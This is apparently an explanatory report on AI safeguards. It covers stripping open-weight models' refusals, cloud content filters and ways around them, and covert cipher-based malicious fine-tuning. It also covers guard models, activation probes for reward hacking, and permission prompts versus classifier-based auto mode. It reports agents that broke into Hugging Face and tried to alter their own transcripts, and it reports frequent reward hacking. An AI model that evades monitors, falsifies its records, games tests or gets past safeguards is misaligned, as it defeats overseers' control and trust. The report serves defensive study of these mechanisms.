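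The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also concludes that tamper-resistant training is promising but has so far been difficult to make robust, according to a summary by Tse and colleagues. WXXI News reports that the assessment puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, an open-weight model with its safeguards removed may be able to do in about a year whatever the best closed models can do today.

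### Judging a model as if its safeguards were gone

If someone will probably remove a model's safeguards soon after release, its maker needs to know what the model could do without them. The maker can find out by removing the safeguards itself before release and testing the result, which researchers call worst-case testing. Counting how often the released version refuses requests doesn't measure what the model could do once its safeguards are gone.

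In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI deliberately removed the safeguards from gpt-oss-120b. They assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then used OpenAI's best methods to train it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

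The altered versions did worse overall in OpenAI's internal tests than o3, one of its hosted models. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the biology version did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

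This is a much stricter test than counting refusals, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result applies only to the methods of 2025. Later methods may elicit more capability from the same weights, which OpenAI can't withdraw. On the other hand, the researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated how far gpt-oss was ahead, and therefore how much risk its release added.

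The study also offers a possible reason why data filtering seems to have done little for gpt-oss. Besides filtering out harmful content, OpenAI had roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. Halving a dataset still leaves half of it for the model to learn from, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filters aimed to remove all text on selected subjects.

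Worst-case testing sets a stricter standard for open-weight models than for hosted ones. At the time of the study, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology, but could still offer it because OpenAI ran the model itself and controlled its safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that danger thresholds should be set at a lower level of capability for open-weight models, since their makers can't rely on such controls.

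Thinking Machines Lab, a US developer, also included a worst-case fine-tuning study when it assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own safety tests in 17 languages, using text, images and audio, and gave four outside organisations early access. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its report *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) acknowledges that this comparison is not enough, because a model with no new dangerous abilities can still make existing ones easier to use. The company therefore also considered how easy the model was to access and customise.

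Both companies relied partly on comparisons with models that were already available. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. Over several releases, though, small increases can add up. If each of five successive models scores 4 points higher on a test of dangerous abilities than the best open-weight model before it, each increase looks small, but the fifth model scores 20 points above the starting point. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative change as well as each new model.

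### Releasing weights in stages

Tse and colleagues, in a framework from Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, sort release decisions into three zones. A model is in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone strips its safeguards or fine-tunes it for harm, and its maker can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the maker restricts access or releases the model in stages, perhaps starting with vetted researchers or a hosted version. In the red zone, the maker suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, people other than its maker have to deal with the consequences.

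The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. The company announced the model in mid-August 2026 and let vetted security partners test it first. It then widened access and published the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety assessment, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

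The reason for caution was GLM-5.3's skill at finding security flaws. Z.AI reported that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it gave for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on another test. Nobody had independently verified these results when the journalists Baptista and Chen reported them. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, while Z.AI let anyone download GLM-5.3, which it considered comparable at finding flaws.

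A staged release gives defenders time to prepare before the weights are public. Z.AI published a list of 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects alongside its announcement, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If the maintainers of those projects fixed the flaws before the weights came out, attackers could do less with the model. But two weeks is a short time to fix that many flaws, and users then have to install the fixes. Z.AI also said it would limit the most sensitive attack features to vetted partners. It can enforce that limit on its own servers, but a safeguard inside the published weights can be removed like any other.

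By October, someone had uploaded a version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards to Hugging Face and openly advertised it for offensive hacking. Hugging Face took it down, but other versions without safeguards stayed up. 何 reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

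Some evidence suggests that the danger was smaller than critics of open release feared. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites tests by the US and UK governments' AI institutes of Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it in 20 on average. This is encouraging about the open-weight models of mid-2026, but the tests were not of GLM-5.3 itself, and a few months can make a large difference in this field.

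Thinking Machines Lab says staging is difficult because defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, but wider access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Its answer is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. Moving slowly also has a drawback, because what defenders learn from one model soon becomes out of date. Staging delays removal and may reduce the damage, but it doesn't make the safeguards in the final release harder to remove.

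### What removable safeguards are still good for

A safeguard that anyone can remove in ten minutes is nearly worthless against weakest-link harms, such as help with making a pathogen. A developer that counts refusals as a reason to release a model with dangerous knowledge is relying on a protection that may last less than a day.

Most users of open-weight models never handle the weights, though. A customer who sends abusive requests to the coffee-machine firm's assistant can't alter the model on the firm's server. They might still trick it with a clever prompt, but a copy on Hugging Face with its safeguards removed doesn't weaken the firm's copy. The same holds for any app that runs the original model. For harms that add up across users, each refusal in those apps still reduces the total.

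Tse and colleagues make a similar case for guard models that ship with the weights. Anyone can switch them off, but they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give developers a starting point for their own protections. Refusals have much the same effect. Someone who asks a harmful question on impulse has to learn that models without refusals exist, find one and get it running, and some people will give up first. Nobody has measured how many do, and the number probably falls as the tools get easier to use.

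A refusal can also interrupt a conversation that is pushing a user towards harm. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he worries less about the information that models without safeguards give users than about the encouragement. He described a bubbly assistant praising a plan to build a bomb, and feared its effect on someone with no other social contact.

Some people have good reasons to want fewer refusals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the hub's security team asked a commercial model to analyse the attack logs, but its safeguards blocked the request because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. ThreatDown recounts that the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Weidmann claims that most demand for models with their safeguards removed comes from legitimate research, though he offers no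 independent evidence and has an interest in defending his own tool. He also objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, especially as nobody can control a stripped model once it is released. The researcher Andrew Arditi suggests looking for a middle way that lets people customise a model's refusals without removing nearly all of them. This could meet much of the legitimate demand. For example, a security team could allow questions about malware while the model still refuses to help with a bomb. Customisation wouldn't stop anyone who wanted all the refusals gone, but fewer people would have a reason to make, download and recommend fully stripped copies.

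That would also help developers who never wanted a stripped model. If the coffee-machine firm searched a hub for a small, fast version of a popular model, it could easily pick a stripped copy without recognising the label, or a later model that was built on a stripped copy but no longer carried the label. The firm might find out only when a customer showed it what the assistant had said.

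## What can cloud platforms enforce that a downloaded model cannot?

A developer who uses a model through a cloud platform never receives the weights, unlike one who downloads the model. If the coffee-machine firm used a cloud platform, its software would send each question over the network, and the platform would run the model on its own machines and return an answer. Every request would pass through software that the firm can't edit.

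A cloud platform that runs a model for its customers can check requests and answers, identify its customers, change a rule for all of them at once, and cut a customer off. If it only rents out a machine, it can still identify customers and close their accounts, but the customer controls the model.

Microsoft has changed which safety checks its cloud platform runs by default. In 2024, its *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* listed three checks as off by default: one for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and two for copying known text or code. By June 2026, all three were on by default. Google, by contrast, doesn't update the adjustable filters of a model version it has already released, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. This prevents a filter update from breaking a working application, but any weakness in the old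 filter remains until the developer moves to a newer model.

Customers can also lose access to a model they depend on. Virtualization Review (2026) saw the problems with access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a sign of how fragile such access is when safety, capacity and government oversight conflict.

### Microsoft's default filters

Microsoft Foundry is the part of the Azure cloud where developers find and run models. Microsoft sells many of these models itself and applies default filters to all of those except audio models such as Whisper. Classifiers sort each prompt and answer into four categories of harm and rate its severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filters block anything rated medium or high. The examples in the table follow Microsoft's definitions for text.

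| Category | Low: allowed by default | Medium: blocked by default |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and fairness | A general insult, such as calling someone stupid | A claim that old people should not be hired |
| Sexual | A sex scene in fiction that is not very graphic | An explicit description of sexual activity |
| Violence | A defence of physically punishing children | A request for instructions for attacking someone |
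| Self-harm | A plea for advice after a friend's suicide | A message urging someone to harm themselves |

High severity covers material such as terrorist propaganda, child sexual abuse and instructions for suicide. For image generation, the default also includes checks for deceptive pictures of political candidates and depictions of public figures.

These filters suit harms that add up across many users, such as harassment. They fit weakest-link harms less well because none of the four categories specifically covers hacking or biology. A question about growing a virus can be entirely technical and contain nothing a violence classifier would recognise. For such requests, the platform has to rely on the model refusing or lacking the knowledge, or on other monitoring.

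### What a customer can change

Any customer can set each category's threshold to low, medium or high, but turning a filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. The same restriction applies to changing abuse monitoring, and some advanced models have stricter conditions.

The limit is fairly loose. Customers can choose the high threshold without asking anyone, and at that setting the filter allows everything in the right-hand column of the table, including requests for instructions for attacking someone, though the model may still refuse. Microsoft only prevents ordinary customers from removing the check for the most severe material on their own.

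The customer creates a new set of filters and assigns it to a model. Microsoft also lets developers choose a different set for a single request, overriding the model's usual one. Agents (models that can use tools) inherit their model's filters unless the developer assigns them another set, which replaces the model's completely. Developers can therefore replace a model's strict filters with weaker ones for a particular request or agent.

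Developers can also change the threshold in the wrong direction by mistake. Microsoft's current guide labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", although by its own definitions the low threshold blocks the most. A developer who relied on these labels to choose the strictest filter would get the weakest one available without approval.

### Open-weight models on the same platform

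The default also covers open-weight models that Microsoft hosts and sells. Microsoft lists OpenAI's gpt-oss among the models the default covers, and attaches the same filters to models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. This is an advantage over a download because the filter runs outside the model, so fine-tuning that weakens the model's refusals does not change the filter.

Microsoft's filtering has gaps, however. For two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models that accept images, it covers text but not images. Customers who use Foundry's older "classic" portal may also be able to turn filtering off more easily. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a switch that does this for an individual "serverless" deployment, in which Microsoft runs the model and charges by use. Customers can use the switch at the start or later, and the document mentions no approval.

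The larger gap is in models that run on machines dedicated to one customer. Microsoft offers hundreds of Hugging Face models this way, with no content filter unless the customer connects one. A developer who dislikes the default filter can therefore avoid it without leaving Azure.

Claude models follow different rules because Anthropic operates them itself, even on Azure's machines. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic retains for review any content its safety systems flag. A developer can therefore keep its own checks on a closed model wherever customers buy access, while an open-weight model gets only the checks its host applies.

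### How Amazon and Google differ

Amazon Bedrock, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), leaves the choice of filters to customers, who have to create a "guardrail" before Bedrock can screen anything. But it gives more help than Azure to a company that wants one rule for all its teams. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), a central security team can impose a guardrail on every account in its organisation. Teams can add their own checks, which Bedrock applies alongside the central guardrail.

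Teams can't edit the central guardrail, although the company can exempt particular models. Central control also means that one mistake can affect many accounts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* warns that a wrong identifier in the policy can leave the safeguards unenforced and stop accounts from using Bedrock's models.

Google has adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. They are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Customers can't change the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information.

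Google also offers Model Armor, a separate screening service that Google Cloud says can check models on any cloud if the developer's software calls it. An organisation can set minimum rules for Model Armor's templates, but Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* says blocking can be enforced only project by project. Where such settings conflict, the lower-level setting overrides the higher one, according to Pulumi (2026), which makes tools for managing cloud services.

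| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google (Gemini text models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes, at medium severity | No, the customer creates a guardrail | Adjustable filters off, two fixed filters on |
| Who can switch it off? | Approved customers, with exceptions in the classic portal | The customer, but not a team under a central guardrail | Any customer for adjustable filters, nobody for fixed ones |
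| Which models? | Those Microsoft sells, including open-weight ones, except audio | Bedrock models that the customer has not excluded | Gemini, with Model Armor available for others |
| Can an organisation impose it everywhere? | It can audit minimum levels, in preview | Yes | It can set minimum rules, but blocking is per project |

According to Microsoft, the audit in its column reports deployments with weak filters but does not block them. Azure gives the most protection to a small firm that never opens the settings, but Bedrock may be the better choice for a bank with 300 development teams and a competent security department.

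### Checks in paid fine-tuning services

Some platforms also fine-tune models for customers. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting model on its own servers. The provider can inspect the data first, test the model afterwards and refuse to run it if it fails. A training library on the developer's own machine can recommend such tests but can't stop the developer from running a model that fails them.

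As of 2025, Microsoft's fine-tuning service screened uploaded examples for the same four categories of harm and stopped the job if it found content above a set severity. After training, it simulated conversations with the new model and withheld it from use if too many answers were harmful. OpenAI began screening training data when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, and later added safety tests of the finished model.

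Screening training data for harmful content isn't enough. In a 2023 experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on everyday instructions weakened its refusals, and no filter for harmful content would have flagged those instructions. In another test on OpenAI's service, they trained the model on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught it to be absolutely obedient, and it then gave harmful answers to about 87% of their test requests. Testing the model after training could have caught both problems.

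A determined attacker may get past that test too. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues taught GPT-4 a cipher, then trained it on harmful questions and answers written in that cipher. The examples looked like gibberish to a screening tool. The finished model refused harmful requests written in plain English but complied 99% of the time when they were written in the cipher. OpenAI may have since blocked this method, but the experiment shows why a provider can't treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe. The provider's remaining advantage is that it can delete the model if it discovers the abuse later.

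### What a uniform filter gets wrong

A filter setting shared by thousands of customers will sometimes block harmless text. *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* (Pierre-Yves, March 2025) describes a French chatbot whose instructions told it to ask whether the user preferred the formal or informal word for "you". The filter blocked this as medium-severity sexual content. Pierre-Yves found such errors much more common in French than in English, even though French is one of only eight languages in which Microsoft has specifically trained and tested its text filters. Thai is not one of the eight, so a developer serving customers in Thai has even less reason to assume that the filter works as described.

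Another developer in the same discussion was using GPT-4o to summarise reporting on wartime Sri Lanka, and the filter flagged half the material for violence. The filter may have been working as intended, because Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to genocide and references to known mass shootings, even when the writer doesn't endorse them. But its "safe" level also includes history and journalism, so the definitions don't make clear how the classifier should rate such material.

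In *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, Rehman (2025) reported that phone numbers were triggering the content filter in live customer-service bots, causing missing transcripts and wrong values in text messages. A Microsoft moderator blamed the default filter and suggested a custom one. That explanation is uncertain because the default filter's published categories don't include personal information. The coffee-machine firm would care more about fixing the problem than explaining it, since customers often give a phone number when they arrange a repair.

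Complaints on a support forum show that guardrails sometimes block harmless content, but they don't show how often. The only rate in AWS's announcement is that Bedrock's guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. That figure is the company's own best case, and the announcement doesn't say how much harmless content the guardrails block, which matters more to most developers.

Suppose the coffee-machine firm receives 10,000 messages a month and 10 of them are abusive. A filter that catches 88% of abuse and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages would stop about 9 abusive messages and 100 harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1%, it would stop about 10 harmless messages. The 1% and 0.1% are invented, but the example shows that a developer needs to know both how much abuse a filter catches and how many harmless messages it blocks to judge the filter.

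Filtering also adds to the running cost, $m$ in the cost model. Microsoft estimates that filtering adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it runs. Few people would notice that in a chat, but 100 model calls in a row, with checks on both the input and the output, would take an extra 10 to 20 seconds. In the classic portal, Microsoft may also bill for the filter separately, and it charges for both the check and the model call even when it blocks the request.

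### Customers who leave

A developer who dislikes the filter can move to a host with weaker defaults or run an open-weight model privately. What the developer loses by leaving depends on the model. The weights of DeepSeek and Llama are available elsewhere, so Microsoft's filter constrains a developer using them only as long as Azure is more convenient. Closed models are available only through the companies licensed to run them, so a developer who leaves those companies loses access to the model. Platform safeguards are therefore strongest when the hosted model is clearly better than anything people can download, and they weaken as downloadable models catch up.

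A filter can still be useful when some of the people it blocks go elsewhere. If a platform blocks 1,000 people who want abusive messages written and 300 of them go elsewhere, the filter has still stopped the other 700. But if they want help making a pathogen, the 300 who moved may include the one person who would use it to cause serious harm.

Legitimate customers also leave cloud platforms, sometimes because of the safeguards. InfoQ (2026) reported that content flagged for Anthropic's safety review could leave the Azure boundary, and quoted an anonymous practitioner who said a big Dutch bank barred Claude on Foundry because of how the service handled data. A bank that moves to a privately run open-weight model for this reason would also lose the platform's filter and monitoring.

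### Cloud companies as a point of oversight

Governments could also regulate AI through cloud platforms. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should have legal duties to help. These companies would secure AI systems against theft and attack, keep records that inform policymakers about large projects, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules.

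The proposal covers rented machines as well as hosted models. Providers usually know how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Heim and colleagues argue that such information, most of which providers already have, can show whether the customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computation the work has used. Providers could then report the largest projects without looking at customers' data.

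Verification starts with identifying the customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that providers check their customers' identities as banks do, partly to close loopholes in export controls. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes one such loophole. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through AWS, and this came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

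Privacy is an obvious objection. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, warns that oversight through computing providers raises constitutional problems in the United States if it requires access to encrypted data or forces companies to build ways to decrypt it. Counting chips and hours avoids much of that intrusion but reveals much less. In those counts, fine-tuning a model on support conversations looks the same as fine-tuning it to remove refusals, and both can be too small to notice.

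Requiring cloud companies to inspect their customers could also add to the market power of the largest ones. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell their own models and host those of competitors, so inspections could give them commercially useful information. A company with thousands of compliance staff can also afford identity checks more easily than a small host can. Limiting the checks to customers who rent very large numbers of chips would reduce both problems and exempt the coffee-machine firm.

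Strict rules in one country could also send customers to providers in another, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption key. They cited a 2023 order by President Biden as an example of the United States starting to require records from computing providers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Support for customer identification has continued since then, and both administrations have proposed a customer identification scheme.

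A threshold based on computing power can still identify a company training a leading model from scratch, because that takes tens of thousands of chips, which few places have. It misses someone who removes the safeguards from a small open-weight model on a laptop, without a cloud account.

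## What can serving software and agent tools do by default?

Cloud platforms' filters don't protect a developer who downloads a model and runs it privately. If the coffee-machine firm serves its own fine-tuned assistant, any check on the conversations has to come from the serving program, the gateway or the firm's application.

| Where the check sits | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The user's message and any documents that come with it | A classifier that looks for hidden instructions |
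| Inside the model | The numbers the model computes as it processes text | A probe |
| After the model | The finished answer or image | Stable Diffusion's image checker |
| Around the tools | A command, file change or web request that the model wants to make | A permission prompt |

Checks on tool use matter most for agents, because an agent can delete a folder or send a file to a stranger without writing anything a text filter would flag.

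### The image checker that came with Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in August 2022. Many developers ran it through Diffusers, a Hugging Face library that checked every finished image by default. The checker used CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, to measure how close the image was to each of 17 unwanted concepts. If the image was too close to any of them, the user got a black image and a suggestion to try a different prompt. If the image matched any of three additional concepts, all related to children, the checker became stricter.

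As with PyTorch's safe mode, a developer could switch the checker off with one argument, in this case `safety_checker=None`. Diffusers then printed a warning that advised keeping the checker on in anything open to the public.

The checker's makers published its 17 blocked concepts only as lists of numbers, so users couldn't tell what they were. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out the words in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) and found that all 17 concerned sexual content. The checker let violent and gory images through, though a developer could easily have assumed from the name "safety checker" that it blocked them.

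The default also did not carry over to all later models. The checker was a separate part of each model's repository, so anyone who published a fine-tuned version could leave it out, leaving its users without a checker. When Diffusers added support for the larger Stable Diffusion XL in 2023, it included no image checker. It added an invisible watermark instead, if the developer had installed the watermarking software.

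### What the serving programs leave to the developer

In their 2025 releases, three of the most popular programs for serving language models, vLLM, Ollama and llama.cpp, ran no guard model by default. They passed the prompt to the model and returned whatever it generated. By default, Ollama and llama.cpp's server accepted connections only from the same machine, while vLLM accepted them from any machine that could reach it. None of the three required a password or key unless the operator set one.

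The maintainers of a serving program have practical reasons to leave out a guard model. A guard model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision. That may be as much as the model it protects, and a laptop running a small model may not have room for both. The guard model also delays every answer. The maintainers would also have to choose one set of rules for everyone, as the maintainers of a training library would. A gateway such as LiteLLM can call a guard model on each request, but the developer has to configure it.

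### Guard models and who writes their rules

Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations instead of continuing them. The application sends it a conversation, and it returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a code for the category of harm. A cautious developer runs it on both the user's message and the answer.

Spisak, Greco and colleagues list several alternatives in a 2024 survey for the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations. IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma do a similar job. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to take control of a model, including instructions hidden in documents, and works best if developers fine-tune it on their own data. The survey's 110 respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10, but they did not trust existing safety tests and most often asked for better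 ones. Without good tests, developers can't easily tell which of these guards is worth the delay.

A fixed list of harms also misses much of what developers worry about. Llama Guard, for example, has no category for inventing a refund policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, lets developers write their own rules. According to Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), the developer supplies a written policy as the system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and the text to be judged as the user's message. The model reasons through the policy and returns a classification, with its reasons if the developer wants them.

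The coffee-machine firm's policy could state that customers have 30 days to return a machine, and that any answer promising more breaks the rules. If the firm extends the period to 60 days, it can edit one line without retraining anything. When the guard blocks a harmless answer, the reasons may show which sentence of the policy was unclear.

gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before each verdict, which OpenAI acknowledged at the release takes time and computing power. OpenAI also acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. A small firm is unlikely to have that many examples, but it would still have to write a good policy, and Hugging Face points out that OpenAI has not published the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. In the cost model, gpt-oss-safeguard removes the part of $F$ for collecting and labelling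 data but adds a part for writing and testing rules.

Shared policies would reduce that burden. Hugging Face calls for common lists of risks and public registries of safeguards, and it works with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched in February 2025. ROOST runs a community where developers share what they have learned about open safety models, including gpt-oss-safeguard. A guard model only produces verdicts, so a company with many users also needs tools to act on them. ROOST takes over such tools from the companies that built them and maintains them as free software. Osprey, which began at the chat company Discord, lets a team write rules that detect and respond to abuse in real time, and Coop gives human moderators a place to review flagged material. Developers still have to find and install these tools themselves.

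Guard models built for chat may work less well for agents. *When benchmarks lie*, an evaluation of classifiers for malicious prompts, notes that Llama Guard and Prompt Guard cannot take an agent's tool descriptions as input. It also found that asking a model whether prompts were malicious gave worse results than training a classifier on the same model's internal activity. The researchers suspect that this activity contains signs of a malicious prompt that the model has trouble expressing in its answers.

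### Reading a model's internal activity

A classifier of that kind is called a probe. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, $h$. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

To find the weights $w$, researchers can run the model on examples of good and bad behaviour, average $h$ over each set, and subtract:

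$$w = \bar h_{\text{bad}} - \bar h_{\text{good}}.$$

The constant $b$ determines how readily the probe raises an alarm.

Probes are attractive as defaults because they need almost no extra computation, since the model has already produced $h$. Using a second, equally capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of a service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that probes did about as well as medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that might lead to serious harm, using about a millionth of the computation.

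Goodfire, the company behind the work on tracing lost refusals, has built probes for several purposes, including finding personal data in English and Japanese messages to AI agents at the Japanese technology company Rakuten. Probes trained on made-up messages with the help of sparse autoencoders generalized to real messages much better than other probes did.

In September 2026 the company turned to reward hacking, in which a model passes its test without doing the intended task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applied the subtraction above to simple artificial coding examples and found a pattern of activity that accompanies cheating. To check what the pattern meant, the researchers looked for the ordinary web text that produced it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use.

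Probes for this pattern caught cases that another language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning. Written records can mislead. For example, some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to alter their own transcripts. Internal activity is probably harder for an agent to disguise, although training a model against a probe might teach it to do so.

The main technical weakness is that a probe may fail on inputs unlike its training examples. In the Gemini study, probes trained on short texts could fail on long ones and had to be redesigned. A probe also works only on the model it was trained on, so vLLM's maintainers could not ship one for every model. But a model's maker could publish a probe with the weights, and the serving program could load it automatically. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal activity, so the developer would then need to retest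 the probe.

### How many of the alarms would be right?

Goodfire also offers a monitoring tool through Baseten, a company that hosts models. The tool reportedly catches 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of good ones. How useful that is depends on how common bad sessions are. If $p$ is the share of sessions that are bad, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.94\,p}{0.94\,p + 0.087\,(1-p)}.$$

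Suppose a developer runs 1,500 sessions and 1% of them, or 15, are bad. The tool catches about 14 of the 15, but it also flags about 129 of the 1,485 good sessions, so only about one flagged session in ten is bad. If the tool cut off every session it flagged, it would interrupt about 129 good sessions in order to stop about 14 bad ones.

The same tool's alarms would be right far more often where bad behaviour is common. Goodfire tested three leading open-weight models on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, using a broad definition that included reasoning about hidden tests. If half of the 1,500 sessions were bad, the tool would catch 705 of them and raise 65 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten would be right. A laboratory could reasonably use those alarms to stop a training run automatically, but the coffee-machine firm could not do the same,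 because its customers mostly ask about deliveries and bad behaviour is rarer.

For rare problems, a probe is better as a first stage. The developer could send only the 143 flagged sessions, out of 1,500, to a guard model or a person, which would cut the amount of careful review by about nine tenths. *When benchmarks lie* similarly concluded that its own classifier raised too many false alarms to work without further checks. A sensible default would therefore record an alarm or trigger another check, and let the developer decide whether to block anything.

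### Permission prompts that people stop reading

Agent tools have relied heavily on asking the user for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally let the model read files freely but asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as deliberately conservative. The default also meant developers couldn't start a large task and walk away.

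Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and the company's later figure is 97%. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, which suggests that they pay attention when a question matters.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

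The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. That could explain a low overall rate, but not why the rate fell as the number of prompts grew.

Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users had used that mode or told the program to stop asking about commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules to approve certain commands in advance, and many of the rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. For example, a rule that permits any Python program also permits one that deletes the user's files.

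In the cost model, the prompts have a high $m$ and a very low $s$. Unlike multifactor sign-in, they interrupt the user dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic responded by lowering $m$. On 14 August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its subscriptions. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the classifier uses. Customers on its Enterprise plan and people using Claude Code through cloud platforms had to opt in at first. On 22 October the company announced it would extend the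 default to most of its Claude apps.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the paid study (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

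Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file try to take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of the protection in the test came from the models themselves. Anyone running a less resistant model in the same tool shouldn't expect the same result.

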